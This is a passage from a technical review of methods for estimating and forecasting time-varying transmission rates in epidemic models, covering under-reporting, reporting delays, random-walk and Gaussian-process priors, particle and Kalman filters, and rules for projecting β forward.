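In *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, Trejo and Hengartner (2022) show that under-reporting does not distort the estimate of β early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible, but later makes it too low. Suppose 40,000 people in the town have caught the disease but only a quarter of them appear in the reports. The analyst believes 90,000 people are still susceptible, not 60,000, and estimates β at 0.27 instead of 0.4. Trejo and Hengartner warn that officials might then call an epidemic under control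 too soon.

They also proved that the data can determine both β and the reporting fraction once S has fallen noticeably. Infections grow more slowly as immunity builds up, and the amount of slowing indicates how many people have actually been infected. On this basis, they estimated that the United States reported 30–60% of its COVID-19 infections between January 2020 and May 2021. The proof treats β and the reporting fraction as constant. If β can drift, a gradual fall in β can produce the same slowing, so the data no longer determine the reporting fraction.

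A changing reporting fraction causes a different error. If the fraction rises by 2% a day while a country builds up its testing, reported cases grow faster than infections by about 0.02 per day. The formula then overestimates β by about 0.02 when nearly everyone is susceptible. In the town, where 80% of people are susceptible, the error is 0.025.

Such a rise is plausible for a while, since a month of it would take the reporting fraction from 20% to 36%. When testing stops expanding, the estimated β drops back by the same amount, and the drop can be mistaken for the effect of a measure introduced that week. A forecast of reported cases may still be accurate if testing keeps expanding at the same pace, but a forecast of infections will be too high.

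### The latest weeks

People appear in the case counts some time after infection, because they first have to develop symptoms, take a test and wait for the result. Suppose this delay is between 5 and 15 days, with every length equally likely. The counts up to today then include nobody infected in the last five days, and only half of those infected ten days ago. They therefore contain no information about β over the last five days, and only partial information about the ten days before that.

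Jagan and colleagues shift all reports back by the average delay. In their simulations the delay is two weeks, so the estimates of β stop about two weeks before the last report. Shifting also misdates sudden changes when the delay varies from person to person.

Suppose β drops overnight and delays again range from 5 to 15 days. The drop begins to affect the reports after five days and takes another ten to show fully. An analyst who treats report dates as infection dates will date the change too late. One who shifts all the reports back by ten days will conclude that transmission started to fall five days before it did, perhaps before the government had acted.

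Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, writes that many widely used methods for estimating R(t) ignore the delay, which biases their estimates, especially around interventions. Goldwasser's method, ConvRt, models the spread of delays and places an extra smoothness constraint on the end of the curve. Some such constraint is unavoidable because there are so few data on the last week or two that the estimate there depends mainly on how the analyst assumes β changes from day to day. A forecast that holds β at its latest value uses that same estimate.

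### Can a free rate hide a wrong model?

Pollicott and colleagues treat their theorem as a warning about overfitting. If some β(t) makes the SIR model fit almost any curve, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. The model could fit the number of people in hospital with skiing injuries as well as it fits the number with influenza, as long as the skiing count never fell too fast. Funk and colleagues were concerned that a flexible β in their Ebola model can hide mistakes elsewhere in the model, and this concern applies to every model of this type.

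Fine and Clarkson's method, for example, leaves out deaths among susceptible people, yet the transmission rate β it produces still reproduces the case counts. The omission appears only as a slow decline in β, which someone unaware of this could easily take for a real fall in transmission.

The error is occasionally obvious, but most mistakes will leave the transmission rate β positive and believable. When Demongeot and colleagues assumed an infectious period of ten days, they obtained a negative rate for part of the Chinese epidemic, which is impossible, although the model still matched the case curve perfectly.

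Defenders of time-varying rates can answer that modelers don't have to rely on the counts alone. An antibody survey gives an independent estimate of how many people have had the disease, and therefore of S. If a survey of 1,000 people in the town found antibodies in 40% of them, the 95% interval for that share would be about 37–43%, which puts β between 0.38 and 0.42 and rules out 0.3.

Goldwasser cites antibody surveys indicating that nearly 200 million Americans had caught COVID-19 by February 2022, and notes that researchers can use such surveys to estimate the share of infections that become reported cases. Comparing two surveys taken some months apart would help show whether that share had changed. Antibodies do not always prevent another infection, though, so the number of people without them only approximates S.

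Clinical studies can supply γ. Trejo and Hengartner assume that the time to recovery is known from records of symptoms, hospital admissions and discharges. For a new disease, clinical estimates may vary widely. Demongeot and colleagues list published estimates of 3.5, 8, 9.5 and 11 days for the infectious period of COVID-19. With infections growing by 4% a day, the shortest gives R = 1.14 and the longest 1.44. Three of the four also exceed the limit of about seven days derived from the Chinese case counts. This may be because isolation stops patients from infecting others well before they recover, in which case the γ in the model should be higher than the clinical estimate.

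The remaining reply is to test the model on data that the analyst left out of the fit. A free β can match the past by construction, but this does not ensure that it will predict the following weeks. In the town, a β calculated from two consecutive daily counts gives a growth rate that is typically off by 0.07 per day. If the forecaster holds that β constant for two weeks, the forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of 2.7. With counts a week apart, the random error in the two-week forecast is only about 15%. Held-out data would quickly show the difference, and Jagan and colleagues suggest cross-validation, a test of this kind, for choosing how much to smooth.

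Testing forecasts on held-out data is less effective against problems of identifiability. Models with different values of γ, S(0) or the reporting fraction can forecast the next two weeks almost equally well, as can Weitz and Dushoff's Ebola models with different amounts of transmission after death. Their forecasts diverge when immunity builds up or a policy changes β, but the forecaster has to choose a model before then. A good record on held-out data is therefore a reason to trust a model's short-term forecasts, but a much weaker reason to trust its estimate of β or its predictions about an intervention.

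## Estimating the rate as a hidden process

The direct formula treats each day's β as a separate unknown, so noise in the counts passes into the estimate. An analyst can reduce the noise by adding an assumption about how far β is likely to move from one day to the next. For example, if β is assumed to change little each day and the raw values on three consecutive days are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.29, most of the jump to 0.42 is probably a reporting error.

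The usual framework is a state-space model, which has one set of equations for hidden quantities and another for how the data arise from them. Dureau, Kalogeropoulos and Baguelin (2012), in *Capturing the time-varying drivers of an epidemic using stochastic dynamical systems*, treated β as one of the hidden quantities and used such a model to follow transmission during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in England. Cazelles and colleagues extended the method to diseases that return year after year.

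### The equations

For the SIR model, the state-space version is:

dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

d log β = σ dW

y(k) ~ Poisson( ρ C(k) )

The first two lines are the usual epidemic equations. In the third, W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a day is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of earlier changes. The volatility σ scales those changes. In the last line, the observation equation, the reported count y(k) for week k is a random draw with mean ρC(k), where C(k) is the number of new infections that week and ρ is the reporting fraction. Counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so many analysts use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for this variation.

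Taken a day at a time, the equation for the rate is a random walk:

log β(t+1) = log β(t) + σ ε

Here ε is a new draw from the same normal distribution each day. The analyst does not have to decide in advance whether β rises, falls or oscillates.

The logarithm keeps β positive, as a transmission rate must be, and makes the steps proportional. With σ = 0.05, β typically changes by about 5% a day whether it is 0.4 or 0.04, and it is as likely to double as to halve. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical size of their total grows with the square root of time. After 14 days the typical change in log β is 0.05 × √14 = 0.19, and 95% of paths end within a factor of 1.44 of where they began.

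Using a random walk in this way does not require believing that transmission really moves at random. *Inferring the effective reproductive number from deterministic and semi-deterministic compartmental models* makes this point about its own version, dβ = σβ dW, which keeps the mean of β constant over time, whereas the equation above keeps the median constant. With σ = 0.05, the mean and median differ by less than 4% after four weeks.

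### What σ does to the estimate

If σ is zero, the rate β is constant. If σ is very large, yesterday's β gives almost no information about today's, and the method reduces to the noisy direct formula.

The table shows what happens in between if each day's counts give a raw value of β with an independent random error of 10%, and the analyst combines that value with the previous estimate in the best way for the chosen σ.

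| σ per day | Share of the gap to each new raw value that the estimate closes | Random error if β is constant | Error from lag if β falls by 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2% | about 20% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 8% | under 1% |

In the running example, β is 0.25 around day 10 and falling by 2% a day. If it kept falling at that pace until the lag reached its full size, an analyst using σ = 0.01 would overestimate β by about 0.05, enough to double a two-week forecast. The same σ would work very well if β were constant. A good value of σ therefore depends on how fast β changes relative to the noise in the counts.

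### Other assumptions about how a rate moves

The random walk is the simplest of several assumptions in common use. In the table, x stands for log β.

| Assumption | Formula | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | x(t+1) = x(t) + σε | Jagged estimates with wide intervals |
| Integrated Brownian motion | dx = v dt, dv = σ dW | Overshoots when a trend reverses |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | dx = −θ(x − μ) dt + σ dW | Pulls a lasting change back towards μ |
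| Gaussian process | covariance of x(t) and x(t′) = α² exp(−(t − t′)²/ℓ) | Blurs sudden changes, and slow for long series |
| Spline | x(t) = b₁B₁(t) + b₂B₂(t) + … | Rounds off sudden changes |
| Step changes | x(t) = xⱼ from date τⱼ until date τⱼ₊₁ | Turns a gradual drift into a staircase |

In a random walk, the next step is as likely to be up as down, even after ten days of decline. Big jumps are also very unlikely. In the German data that Dehning and colleagues analysed, β dropped from 0.43 to 0.25 in early March 2020. With σ = 0.05, that is about 11 typical daily steps at once, so the estimate would spread the drop over many days.

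In integrated Brownian motion, the slope v takes the random steps and x follows the slope, which gives much smoother curves. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, use a day-by-day equivalent, the second-order random walk, to avoid the excessive variability of the ordinary one:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + σε

If β fell from 0.31 yesterday to 0.30 today, its expected value for tomorrow is 0.29. Extrapolating the trend this way makes forecasts more accurate while the trend continues, but less accurate when it reverses.

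The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a random walk with a pull of strength θ towards a long-run level μ. With θ = 0.1 per day, half of any gap between the process and μ closes in about a week. This makes the process suitable for a temporary disturbance in β, but not for a permanent rise caused by a new variant.

A Gaussian process treats the values of x on any set of days as a single draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The covariance formula determines how similar x is on nearby days, and a larger ℓ gives a smoother curve. The random walk, integrated Brownian motion and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process are also Gaussian processes. In those three, the future depends on the past only through one or two current values, so an analyst can compute them step by step. Bouranis, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics* that the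 computation for a general Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of time points. A series twice as long therefore takes eight times as much computing unless the analyst uses a shortcut.

Some Gaussian processes blur sudden changes less than others. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19*, let log β vary around a straight-line trend, with a correlation of ρ (not a reporting fraction here) between one day and the next and ρ² between days two apart. They tested the model on three simulated epidemics, including one in which β fell by a third every 20 days. The 95% intervals for the reproduction number always contained the true value.

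In a spline, each Bᵢ is a smooth bump covering part of the period, and the coefficient bᵢ sets its height. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant spread and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a study of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, used 11 of these functions. To prevent extreme values, it put priors on the coefficients, which are probability distributions chosen before seeing the data. Inouzhe Valdes, Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Compartmental Disease Models with Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, instead penalise uneven coefficients by giving them a second-order random walk with variance τ². Changing the number of functions from 12 to 8 or 16 barely altered their estimate of β. Once there are enough functions, τ controls the smoothness, much as σ does in a random walk.

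### Which assumption works best?

Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, compared several of these assumptions on log R rather than log β. They simulated 100 year-long outbreaks of a respiratory virus, using an SEIR model in which immunity wears off, and estimated R with the renewal formula. They also ran EpiNow2, a popular software package that puts a Gaussian process on the changes in log R.

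The table gives the average error in R and the average width of the 95% intervals. "Whole year" covers every week of all 100 outbreaks, estimated in hindsight. "Latest week" covers a single outbreak, with each week's estimate based only on data up to that week.

| Assumption | Error, whole year | Width, whole year | Error, latest week | Width, latest week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.060 | 0.45 | 0.118 | 0.57 |
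| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 0.062 | 0.46 | 0.114 | 0.55 |
| Second-order random walk | 0.047 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.119 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian process | 0.056 | 0.27 | 0.091 | 0.49 |
| EpiNow2 | 0.038 | 0.22 | 0.106 | 0.72 |

The smoother assumptions were clearly better for reconstructing the past. The random walk's 95% intervals contained the true R 99.4% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Integrated Brownian motion gave intervals half as wide that still contained the true R 93.8% of the time. The pull towards R = 1 in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process added complexity without improving accuracy.

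A forecast starts from the latest week, where the methods ranked differently. EpiNow2's intervals went from the narrowest to the widest, and the second-order random walk lost its advantage over the ordinary one. Every method's error rose, and most errors about doubled or more. Sebastian and Minin also counted how often the 95% interval lay entirely on the correct side of 1, showing whether infections were growing. It did so in 84% of weeks for integrated Brownian motion, 77% for the random walk and 73% for EpiNow2. These percentages come from 44 weeks of one simulated outbreak, so integrated Brownian motion was ahead of the random walk by only three weeks. The test also left out reporting delays, which make the latest weeks harder to estimate.

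The choice of method matters less when data are plentiful. In Los Angeles County, with about 10 million people, every method except EpiNow2 showed R clearly above 1 by late November 2020. In San Francisco, with about 800,000 people and far fewer cases, the random walk's intervals were sometimes wide enough to obscure the shape of the curve.

Sebastian and Minin caution that the assumptions may behave differently in compartmental models, where the analyst estimates β. Bouranis and colleagues found that no process was best in all their applications. Brownian motion predicted COVID-19 deaths by age group in England best, the smooth squared-exponential process in the table of formulas was better for reproduction numbers in 11 European countries, and the two were about equal for outbreaks of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease.

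### Step changes in Irish influenza

All the smooth assumptions make it hard to tell when transmission changed. Oza, O'Brien and Gleeson (2026) make this criticism of splines in particular in *Detecting changepoints in dynamical systems*, and estimate β for influenza A in Ireland as a series of steps. They used data on hospital inpatients who tested positive in four seasons (2019/20 and 2022/23 to 2024/25), each covering 175 days from September to about the end of February.

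Four changepoints can be placed among 175 days in tens of millions of ways, too many to try one by one. The team's search began with 100 random sets of up to four dates, fitted β between the dates and kept the 20 sets that matched the data best. It then made ten altered copies of each, moving dates by up to four days or deleting some, and again kept the best 20. Next, it drew 100 new sets, giving more weight to dates that appeared often in well-fitting sets. After 50 repetitions for each season, the team combined the results to find four dates to use in every season.

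The first of these dates falls three days into the season. The table gives β and the 2024/25 start date for each period after that date.

| Season | From 11 September | From 12 October | From 12 December | From 5 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| 2022/23 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.308 | 0.098 |
| 2023/24 | 0.570 | 0.256 | 0.310 | 0.187 |
| 2024/25 | 0.658 | 0.230 | 0.374 | 0.142 |
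| Mean | 0.507 | 0.259 | 0.322 | 0.142 |

In this model an infected person is infectious in the community for a little under five days on average. If nearly everyone is susceptible, the last three means correspond to reproduction numbers of about 1.2, 1.5 and 0.7. Oza and colleagues link the December rise to extra social mixing before the holidays and the January fall to the end of the holidays.

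The January fall is large in all four seasons. The December rise is less consistent, since β went up by 63% in 2024/25 but by only 2% in 2019/20. The autumn values are the least reliable. For the three days before the first changepoint, the fitted β was 0.01 in three seasons and 4 in the other, which are the lowest and highest values the search allowed. The model starts every season with one infectious person and the whole population of 5 million susceptible, so the early values of β probably compensate for a wrong starting point.

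The team chose a maximum of four changepoints by trial and error, keeping it low to avoid fitting noise. They propose using the shared dates to forecast future seasons. Their evidence is that these dates fit the four seasons used to choose them, though slightly less well than dates chosen separately for each season.

### A particle filter, step by step

After writing down the equations, the analyst then works out which values of β, S and I are plausible given the counts. A particle filter does this by simulation. Each particle is a complete guess at the hidden quantities.

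Take the town of 100,000 people from earlier, with 80,000 susceptible and 1,000 infectious. Suppose that β was 0.30 yesterday, that σ is 0.1, and that the daily count of new infections has a random error of about 20. Today's count is 260. With only four particles, one round goes like this:

1. Propose rates. Each particle takes its own random step from 0.30. Say the new values of β are 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.34.
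2. Run the model. The number of new infections is βSI/N, which gives 216, 232, 248 and 272. Each particle's S and I change accordingly.
3. Weight by fit. The weight of a particle is the probability of a count of 260 if that particle were correct. As shares of the total, the weights are 4%, 18%, 39% and 39%.
4. Resample. The computer draws four particles from the old ones, with these shares as the chances. A likely result is 0.29 once, 0.31 once and 0.34 twice. The particle with 0.27 has dropped out, and the next day starts again at step 1.

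The weighted average of β is 0.317. The direct formula gives 260/800 = 0.325, so the estimate lies between yesterday's rate and today's raw value.

Real applications need many more particles. Resampling discards histories, so after many rounds the remaining particles may all descend from a few early ones, leaving little variety in the estimates for the distant past. Having many hidden quantities in the model causes another problem. Temfack and Wyse estimate separate rates for four age groups in Ireland, and a particle that fits three groups well but the fourth badly would receive a low weight overall. They therefore weight and resample each age group separately, while still letting the groups infect one another when the model runs.

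### Particle MCMC and cheaper filters

The filter above needs values for σ, γ, the reporting fraction and the starting conditions, and it also provides a way to judge them. Each day's average weight, before conversion to shares, approximates the probability of that day's count under the model, given the data up to the day before. The product of these averages over all days estimates the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole series under those parameter values.

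Particle MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) uses the likelihood from the particle filter to estimate the parameters along with β. It proposes a new set of parameter values, runs the whole filter, and compares the resulting likelihood and prior probability with those of the current set. It always accepts a better set and sometimes accepts a worse one. After many repetitions, the accepted sets show the range of plausible values, and the uncertainty in β includes the uncertainty in σ and γ.

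Cazelles and colleagues used 10,000 particles and 100,000 repetitions, or about a billion simulated epidemics. A typical run took just under a day on a 40-core server. When new data arrive, the analyst generally has to run the whole procedure again. Temfack and Wyse avoid this with SMC², which keeps many sets of parameter values, each with its own particle filter. It reweights the sets with every new count.

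An analyst can also use ordinary MCMC and treat every daily step of β as an unknown, but the number of unknowns then grows with the length of the epidemic. *An approximate diffusion process for environmental stochasticity in infectious disease transmission modelling* reports that this makes the computation too slow for real-time use. It replaces the random walk with a sum of sine waves, which needs far fewer random numbers.

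Kalman filters are cheaper still because they track only a mean and a measure of uncertainty. In the town, the prediction for today is β = 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The raw value from the count is 0.325 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The filter averages the two according to their precision:

weight on the raw value = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.025²) = 0.59

new estimate = 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.025 = 0.315

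This is very close to the 0.317 from the particle simulation, but takes one line of arithmetic. The earlier table on σ comes from repeating this calculation day after day until the weight settles.

The Kalman filter is exact only when the equations are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. The SIR model multiplies β, S and I together, so analysts use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the current estimate. The approximation is likely to be poor when there are few cases or when β may have jumped. Cazelles and colleagues use the extended filter to find good starting values quickly, then switch to particle MCMC for the final results.

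*Adaptive Bayesian Learning and Forecasting of Epidemic Evolution* (Gaglione, Braca and colleagues, 2020) uses a different shortcut, adapted from methods for tracking ships and missiles. It restricts the infection and recovery rates to a preset list of values and updates the probability of each value every day. In this method, a lockdown corresponds to a sharp turn by a tracked target.

### A test with a known rate

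Cazelles and colleagues tested the log random walk on a simulated disease so they could compare the estimated β with the true value. They used an SIRS model, in which recovered people become susceptible again, after seven years on average in this simulation. The population was 10,000 and the infectious period was 14 days. The true β followed a yearly sine wave between 0.39 and 0.91. The simulated data were weekly counts with Poisson noise and no under-reporting.

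They then fitted two models to the counts, one using the correct sine-wave formula with unknown coefficients and the other letting β follow a random walk. The typical error in weekly cases was almost identical, at 4.18 with the sine wave and 4.14 with the random walk. The typical error in β was 0.07 with the sine wave and 0.11 with the random walk, and the range of plausible values was about six times as wide with the random walk. Knowing the right formula clearly helps, but analysts of real epidemics seldom know it.

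In a harder test, the true β combined a yearly cycle with a three-year cycle. The team compared three models of β: one with the correct formula, a misspecified one with only the yearly cycle, and the random walk.

| Model for β | Error in weekly cases | Error in β | Range of plausible β (middle 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cycles (correct) | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Yearly cycle only | 5.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
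| Random walk | 4.83 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The model with the wrong formula had more than three times the random walk's error in its central estimate of β. Its range of plausible values was much narrower than the random walk's and as narrow as the correct model's, so the analyst would have seen no sign of the error in its output.

The problem barely showed in the case counts. The wrong model's typical error in cases was only 8% larger than the random walk's, and its largest percentage error was actually smaller. This is probably partly because S adjusts. If the model's β is too low, fewer people catch the disease, more stay susceptible, and infections rise again. The team also found that changing β by 10% in this model moved the epidemic curves only slightly.

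The test was favourable to the random walk in some ways, because the fitted models had the same structure as the simulation apart from the formula for β, and every infection appeared in the data. To examine what happens when the compartments are wrong, Inouzhe Valdes and colleagues simulated two waves in a population of 2.2 million with a model that had an exposed group, then fitted four models, two of which left that group out. All four reproduced the daily cases almost identically, but only the two with an exposed group came close to the true transmission curve. A spline and a random walk gave similar results within each model, so the choice of compartments mattered more than the smoothness assumption.

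### Choosing σ

Most analysts estimate σ from the data along with the other parameters. This works because the likelihood is lower when σ is too small or too large. In the town, the model predicted 240 new infections for today. A count of 260 has a probability of about 1.2% if σ is 0.01, 1.0% if it is 0.1 and 0.3% if it is 0.5, because a large σ spreads the probability over many counts. For a count of 320, the probabilities for the same three values of σ are less than 0.001%, about 0.06% and about 0.2%. Estimates of σ therefore tend to be small when most days are uneventful and larger when the data include a sudden change.

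The counts alone may not be enough to estimate σ, since a bump in cases can come from a change in β or from noisy reporting. Analysts therefore often give σ a prior. Sebastian and Minin recommend considering how much R would change over the whole period instead of in a single step. If R would typically change by a factor of two over a year, for instance, the weekly step in log R should be about 0.69/√51, or roughly 10%. Cross-validation is another way to choose σ.

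A single σ also has to cover both quiet months and lockdowns. The estimate will probably be too large for the quiet months, making β look jumpy, and too small for the week of a lockdown, making the drop in β look gradual. Sebastian and Minin suggest letting σ itself change over time, though this adds another hidden quantity to estimate from the data.

### Why a good fit is not a good forecast

A curve fitted to past cases looks better than any forecast the analyst could have made at the time, because the estimate of β for each past day also uses later counts. Partly for this reason, every method in Sebastian and Minin's simulations did worse on the latest week than in hindsight.

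The likelihood is a fairer test because it compares each count with a prediction from earlier data, but that prediction is only one step ahead. β changes little over a day or a week, so a model can predict the next count well even if it describes the course of β poorly. A value of σ that suits daily predictions may be quite wrong for a forecast of the next two months.

Zhou and Ji modeled the COVID-19 epidemic in Illinois, and their model passed a formal test of fit on the full series of daily cases. They then used only the first 20 days of data to forecast the rest. The central forecast was too low because the reproduction number had been falling and then rebounded around 21 April 2020. The stay-at-home order was still in force, so a model that included the policy would have missed the rebound too. The 95% interval contained the actual cases, but its upper end was so high that they cut it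 off in the graph. Forecasts for about the next ten days were reasonably accurate, including those made from only 20 days of data.

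## Projecting the rate from its own past

A fitted model gives β for every day up to today, but a forecast also needs future values, which the forecaster has to supply by some rule. The rules in this section use only the rate's estimated history, not outside data such as weather records or policy dates.

In the table, T is the last day with an estimate, h is the number of days ahead, and x is log β.

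| Rule | Formula | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | β(T+h) = β(T) | β is still changing, or its last estimate is poor |
| Average recent values | β(T+h) = mean of the last m values | β changed during those m days |
| Continue the random walk | x(T+h) = x(T+h−1) + σε | The horizon is long and the range becomes too wide to use |
| Continue the trend | β(T+h) = β(T) + bh | The trend slows or reverses |
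| Return to a mean | x(T+h) = μ + a(x(T+h−1) − μ) + σε | The change in β is permanent |
| Repeat a cycle of length P | β(T+h) = β(T+h−P) | Something outside the cycle changes β |
| Follow a decay curve | R falls from R₀ towards a floor | Transmission rises again |

These rules can give very different forecasts from the same history. In the running example, holding β at its day-20 value of 0.2 keeps infections level for the next two weeks, and continuing its fall reduces them to 0.61 times their present level. Using β's average over the last 14 days, 0.235, makes them grow to 1.6 times that level. If β instead drifts back towards its 20-day mean of 0.25, closing a tenth of the gap each day, they grow to 1.4 times that level.

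### Holding the last value

The main argument for holding β constant is that nobody knows beforehand which other formula would be appropriate. *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* considers a formula that also uses the slope of β, but settles on the last value for this reason. The rule works well when conditions are stable. *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of COVID-19 with a state-space method* took Japanese data up to 30 June 2020, held R at 1.4, and came close to the actual case numbers for July, a month in which R changed little.

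*The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a harder test, held in 2015. The organisers simulated four outbreaks with a detailed model of Liberia, added reporting errors, and asked eight teams for forecasts at five dates in each outbreak. Interventions brought three of the outbreaks under control, and the fourth kept growing.

Funk and colleagues entered their semi-mechanistic Ebola model with the "no change" rule. They drew 10,000 combinations of parameter values and the latest β from the fit, held each β constant and ran the model forward. They checked the county forecasts for the first outbreak, which had the best data. The 50% intervals contained 50–60% of the later counts at short horizons but more than 70% at ten weeks, where they were too wide. The 95% intervals contained about 95% of the counts at every horizon. The forecasts also became too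 high as the horizon grew. At ten weeks, fewer than 40% of the counts were above the median forecast, when half should have been.

They attribute the high forecasts to holding the reproduction number constant while it was falling in the simulated data. The counties with the largest errors included one where transmission was about to decline and one where the outbreak came back.

The last value of β is also a weak starting point because case counts lag about two weeks behind infections in this model, so the estimate over those weeks mostly follows the assumed random walk. If an analyst knows that β was exactly 0.2 thirteen days ago and that σ is 0.05 per day, the middle half of the plausible values for today runs from 0.18 to 0.23. With γ = 0.2 and a large population, keeping β constant within this range for ten weeks gives between 0.2 and 6 times the present number of infections.

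Funk and colleagues suggest three remedies: averaging β over the last few time points, replacing the random walk with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process so that β can keep varying in the forecast without its spread growing indefinitely, and fitting only the most recent data. Fitting only recent data addresses another problem. They estimated σ from the whole outbreak, including an early phase that may have had little relevance to the decline.

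In the national forecasts, Viboud and colleagues ranked this model second to last of the eight for accuracy, but among the two best for calibration. The width of its 50% intervals averaged about 160% of the central forecast, compared with about 10% for the two narrowest models. Holding β constant can therefore produce well-calibrated intervals around a central forecast that is not much use.

### Averaging the last few weeks

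Averaging reduces the noise in the last estimate. In *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence*, Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues (2018) applied this rule in the same challenge. They assumed that R had been constant for the last two, three or four weeks, estimated it from those weeks alone, and carried it forward for four more. Their model was one of the two most accurate overall. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk* also uses a two-week window and a four-week forecast in its main results.

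Choosing the window is the hard part. Nouvellet and colleagues used their judgement, based on the challenge's field reports and the recent trend. In the second outbreak, their choice always forecast better than the window that best fitted the recent counts. In the fourth it did worse: 9 of 20 later counts fell inside the 50% intervals, whereas 15 would have done so with the best-fitting windows. Extra information also sometimes led to a worse choice, as when they mistakenly used a short window for their first forecast because safe burials had risen.

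Across all four outbreaks, 34 of 80 counts fell inside their 50% intervals and 67 inside their 95% intervals. The expected numbers were 40 and 76, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow, probably because they did not account for later changes in R.

The fourth outbreak shows how a short window can fail. R stayed above 1 throughout, but reporting noise produced a false dip in the counts before the fourth forecast. Nouvellet and colleagues estimated R at 0.88, with a 50% interval of only 0.85 to 0.91. The other teams did no better. According to Viboud and colleagues, even the model that had generated the data could not predict renewed growth from the noisy counts.

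### Continuing the random walk

A forecaster who estimated β as a random walk can continue the walk into the forecast period. Each simulation draws new random steps, so the forecast allows for future changes in β. If σ is 0.05, log β typically moves by 0.26 over four weeks.

The steps are symmetric in log β, but the resulting case forecast is not. Take β = γ = 0.2 again and suppose that for the next four weeks β is equally likely to be higher or lower by a factor of 1.3:

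| β | Growth rate per day | Infections after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | +0.060 | 5.4 times the present level |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.154 | −0.046 | 0.27 |

The high and low outcomes average 2.8, although the middle value of β gives no growth. One reason is that equal steps in log β are unequal steps in β, so the growth rate rises by 0.060 but falls by only 0.046. The other is that growth compounds, and infections can multiply many times over but cannot fall below zero.

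If β takes a new step every day, with σ = 0.05, the median forecast stays close to the present level. The 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 2 times that level after two weeks and from about 0.24 to 7.5 times after four. In an unlimited population, the mean would be infinite, because rare paths with an enormous β would outweigh all the others. The mean stays finite in real populations because they run out of susceptible people. A few extreme simulations can still dominate it, though, so the median is a much safer central forecast.

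Viboud and colleagues found that the models in the challenge overestimated cases more often than they underestimated them. They suggest two possible causes: the log scale some teams used for transmission and the fall in R built into the outbreaks. The log scale raises the mean of a forecast but hardly moves the median, so it is unlikely to explain the bias Funk and colleagues found by comparing the counts with the median.

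### Continuing a trend

Transmission that has been falling for weeks seems unlikely to stop falling today. The other top performer in the Ebola challenge used a random walk with a steady drift in log R, so its forecasts could continue the decline. Like Nouvellet and colleagues, this team fitted only the later part of each outbreak, so the drift may not fully explain the strong performance.

*Unraveling the COVID-19 hospitalization dynamics in Spain using Bayesian inference* uses a simpler method for hospital planning in Aragon, Spain, projecting R by raising or lowering it 5% every day. This rule was based on observed changes in R, which rose by less than 5% a day while an outbreak was growing and fell by close to 5% a day once restrictions took effect. It was also chosen partly because it was easy to explain to non-technical users.

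A constant percentage change soon gives extreme values. At 5% a day, R would go from 1.5 to 3 in two weeks and to almost 6 in four. A falling trend gives less extreme values, but a forecaster who follows one for too long will predict the end of an epidemic that is only slowing down. The error in log cases grows in proportion to the horizon if a held rate is wrong, but with the square of the horizon if the slope is wrong. Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the error caused by a wrong slope.

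### Returning to a mean

Under a mean-reverting rule, the range of future values eventually stops widening. If σ is 0.05 and a is 0.9, the typical distance of log β from its expected path never exceeds σ/√(1 − a²), or 0.11. A random walk with the same σ passes 0.11 after about five days and reaches 0.23 after three weeks.

Storvik, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2022), in *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to estimate a time varying reproduction number*, compared a random walk, a mean-reverting process and a rule that keeps R constant except for occasional random jumps, using data on COVID-19 in Norway. They fitted an SEIR model to hospital admissions and positive tests up to 1 July 2021 and projected three weeks ahead. The central forecasts were similar, but the uncertainty grew quickly under the random walk and the jump rule. It stayed much steadier under the mean-reverting process,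 which also fitted the past data slightly better. The mean-reverting model forecast admissions and positive tests well and correctly predicted that infections would rise in July.

The mean in this model was R = 1. Storvik and colleagues explain that the Norwegian government tightened restrictions when R rose well above 1 and reopened society when the epidemic seemed under control. A return to 1 was therefore a reasonable guess in Norway, but it would be a poor one for an outbreak that nobody is trying to control or one that is dying out. Storvik and colleagues recommend such simple rules mostly for short-term forecasts, because interventions and feedback keep changing how R behaves.

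### Repeating a cycle

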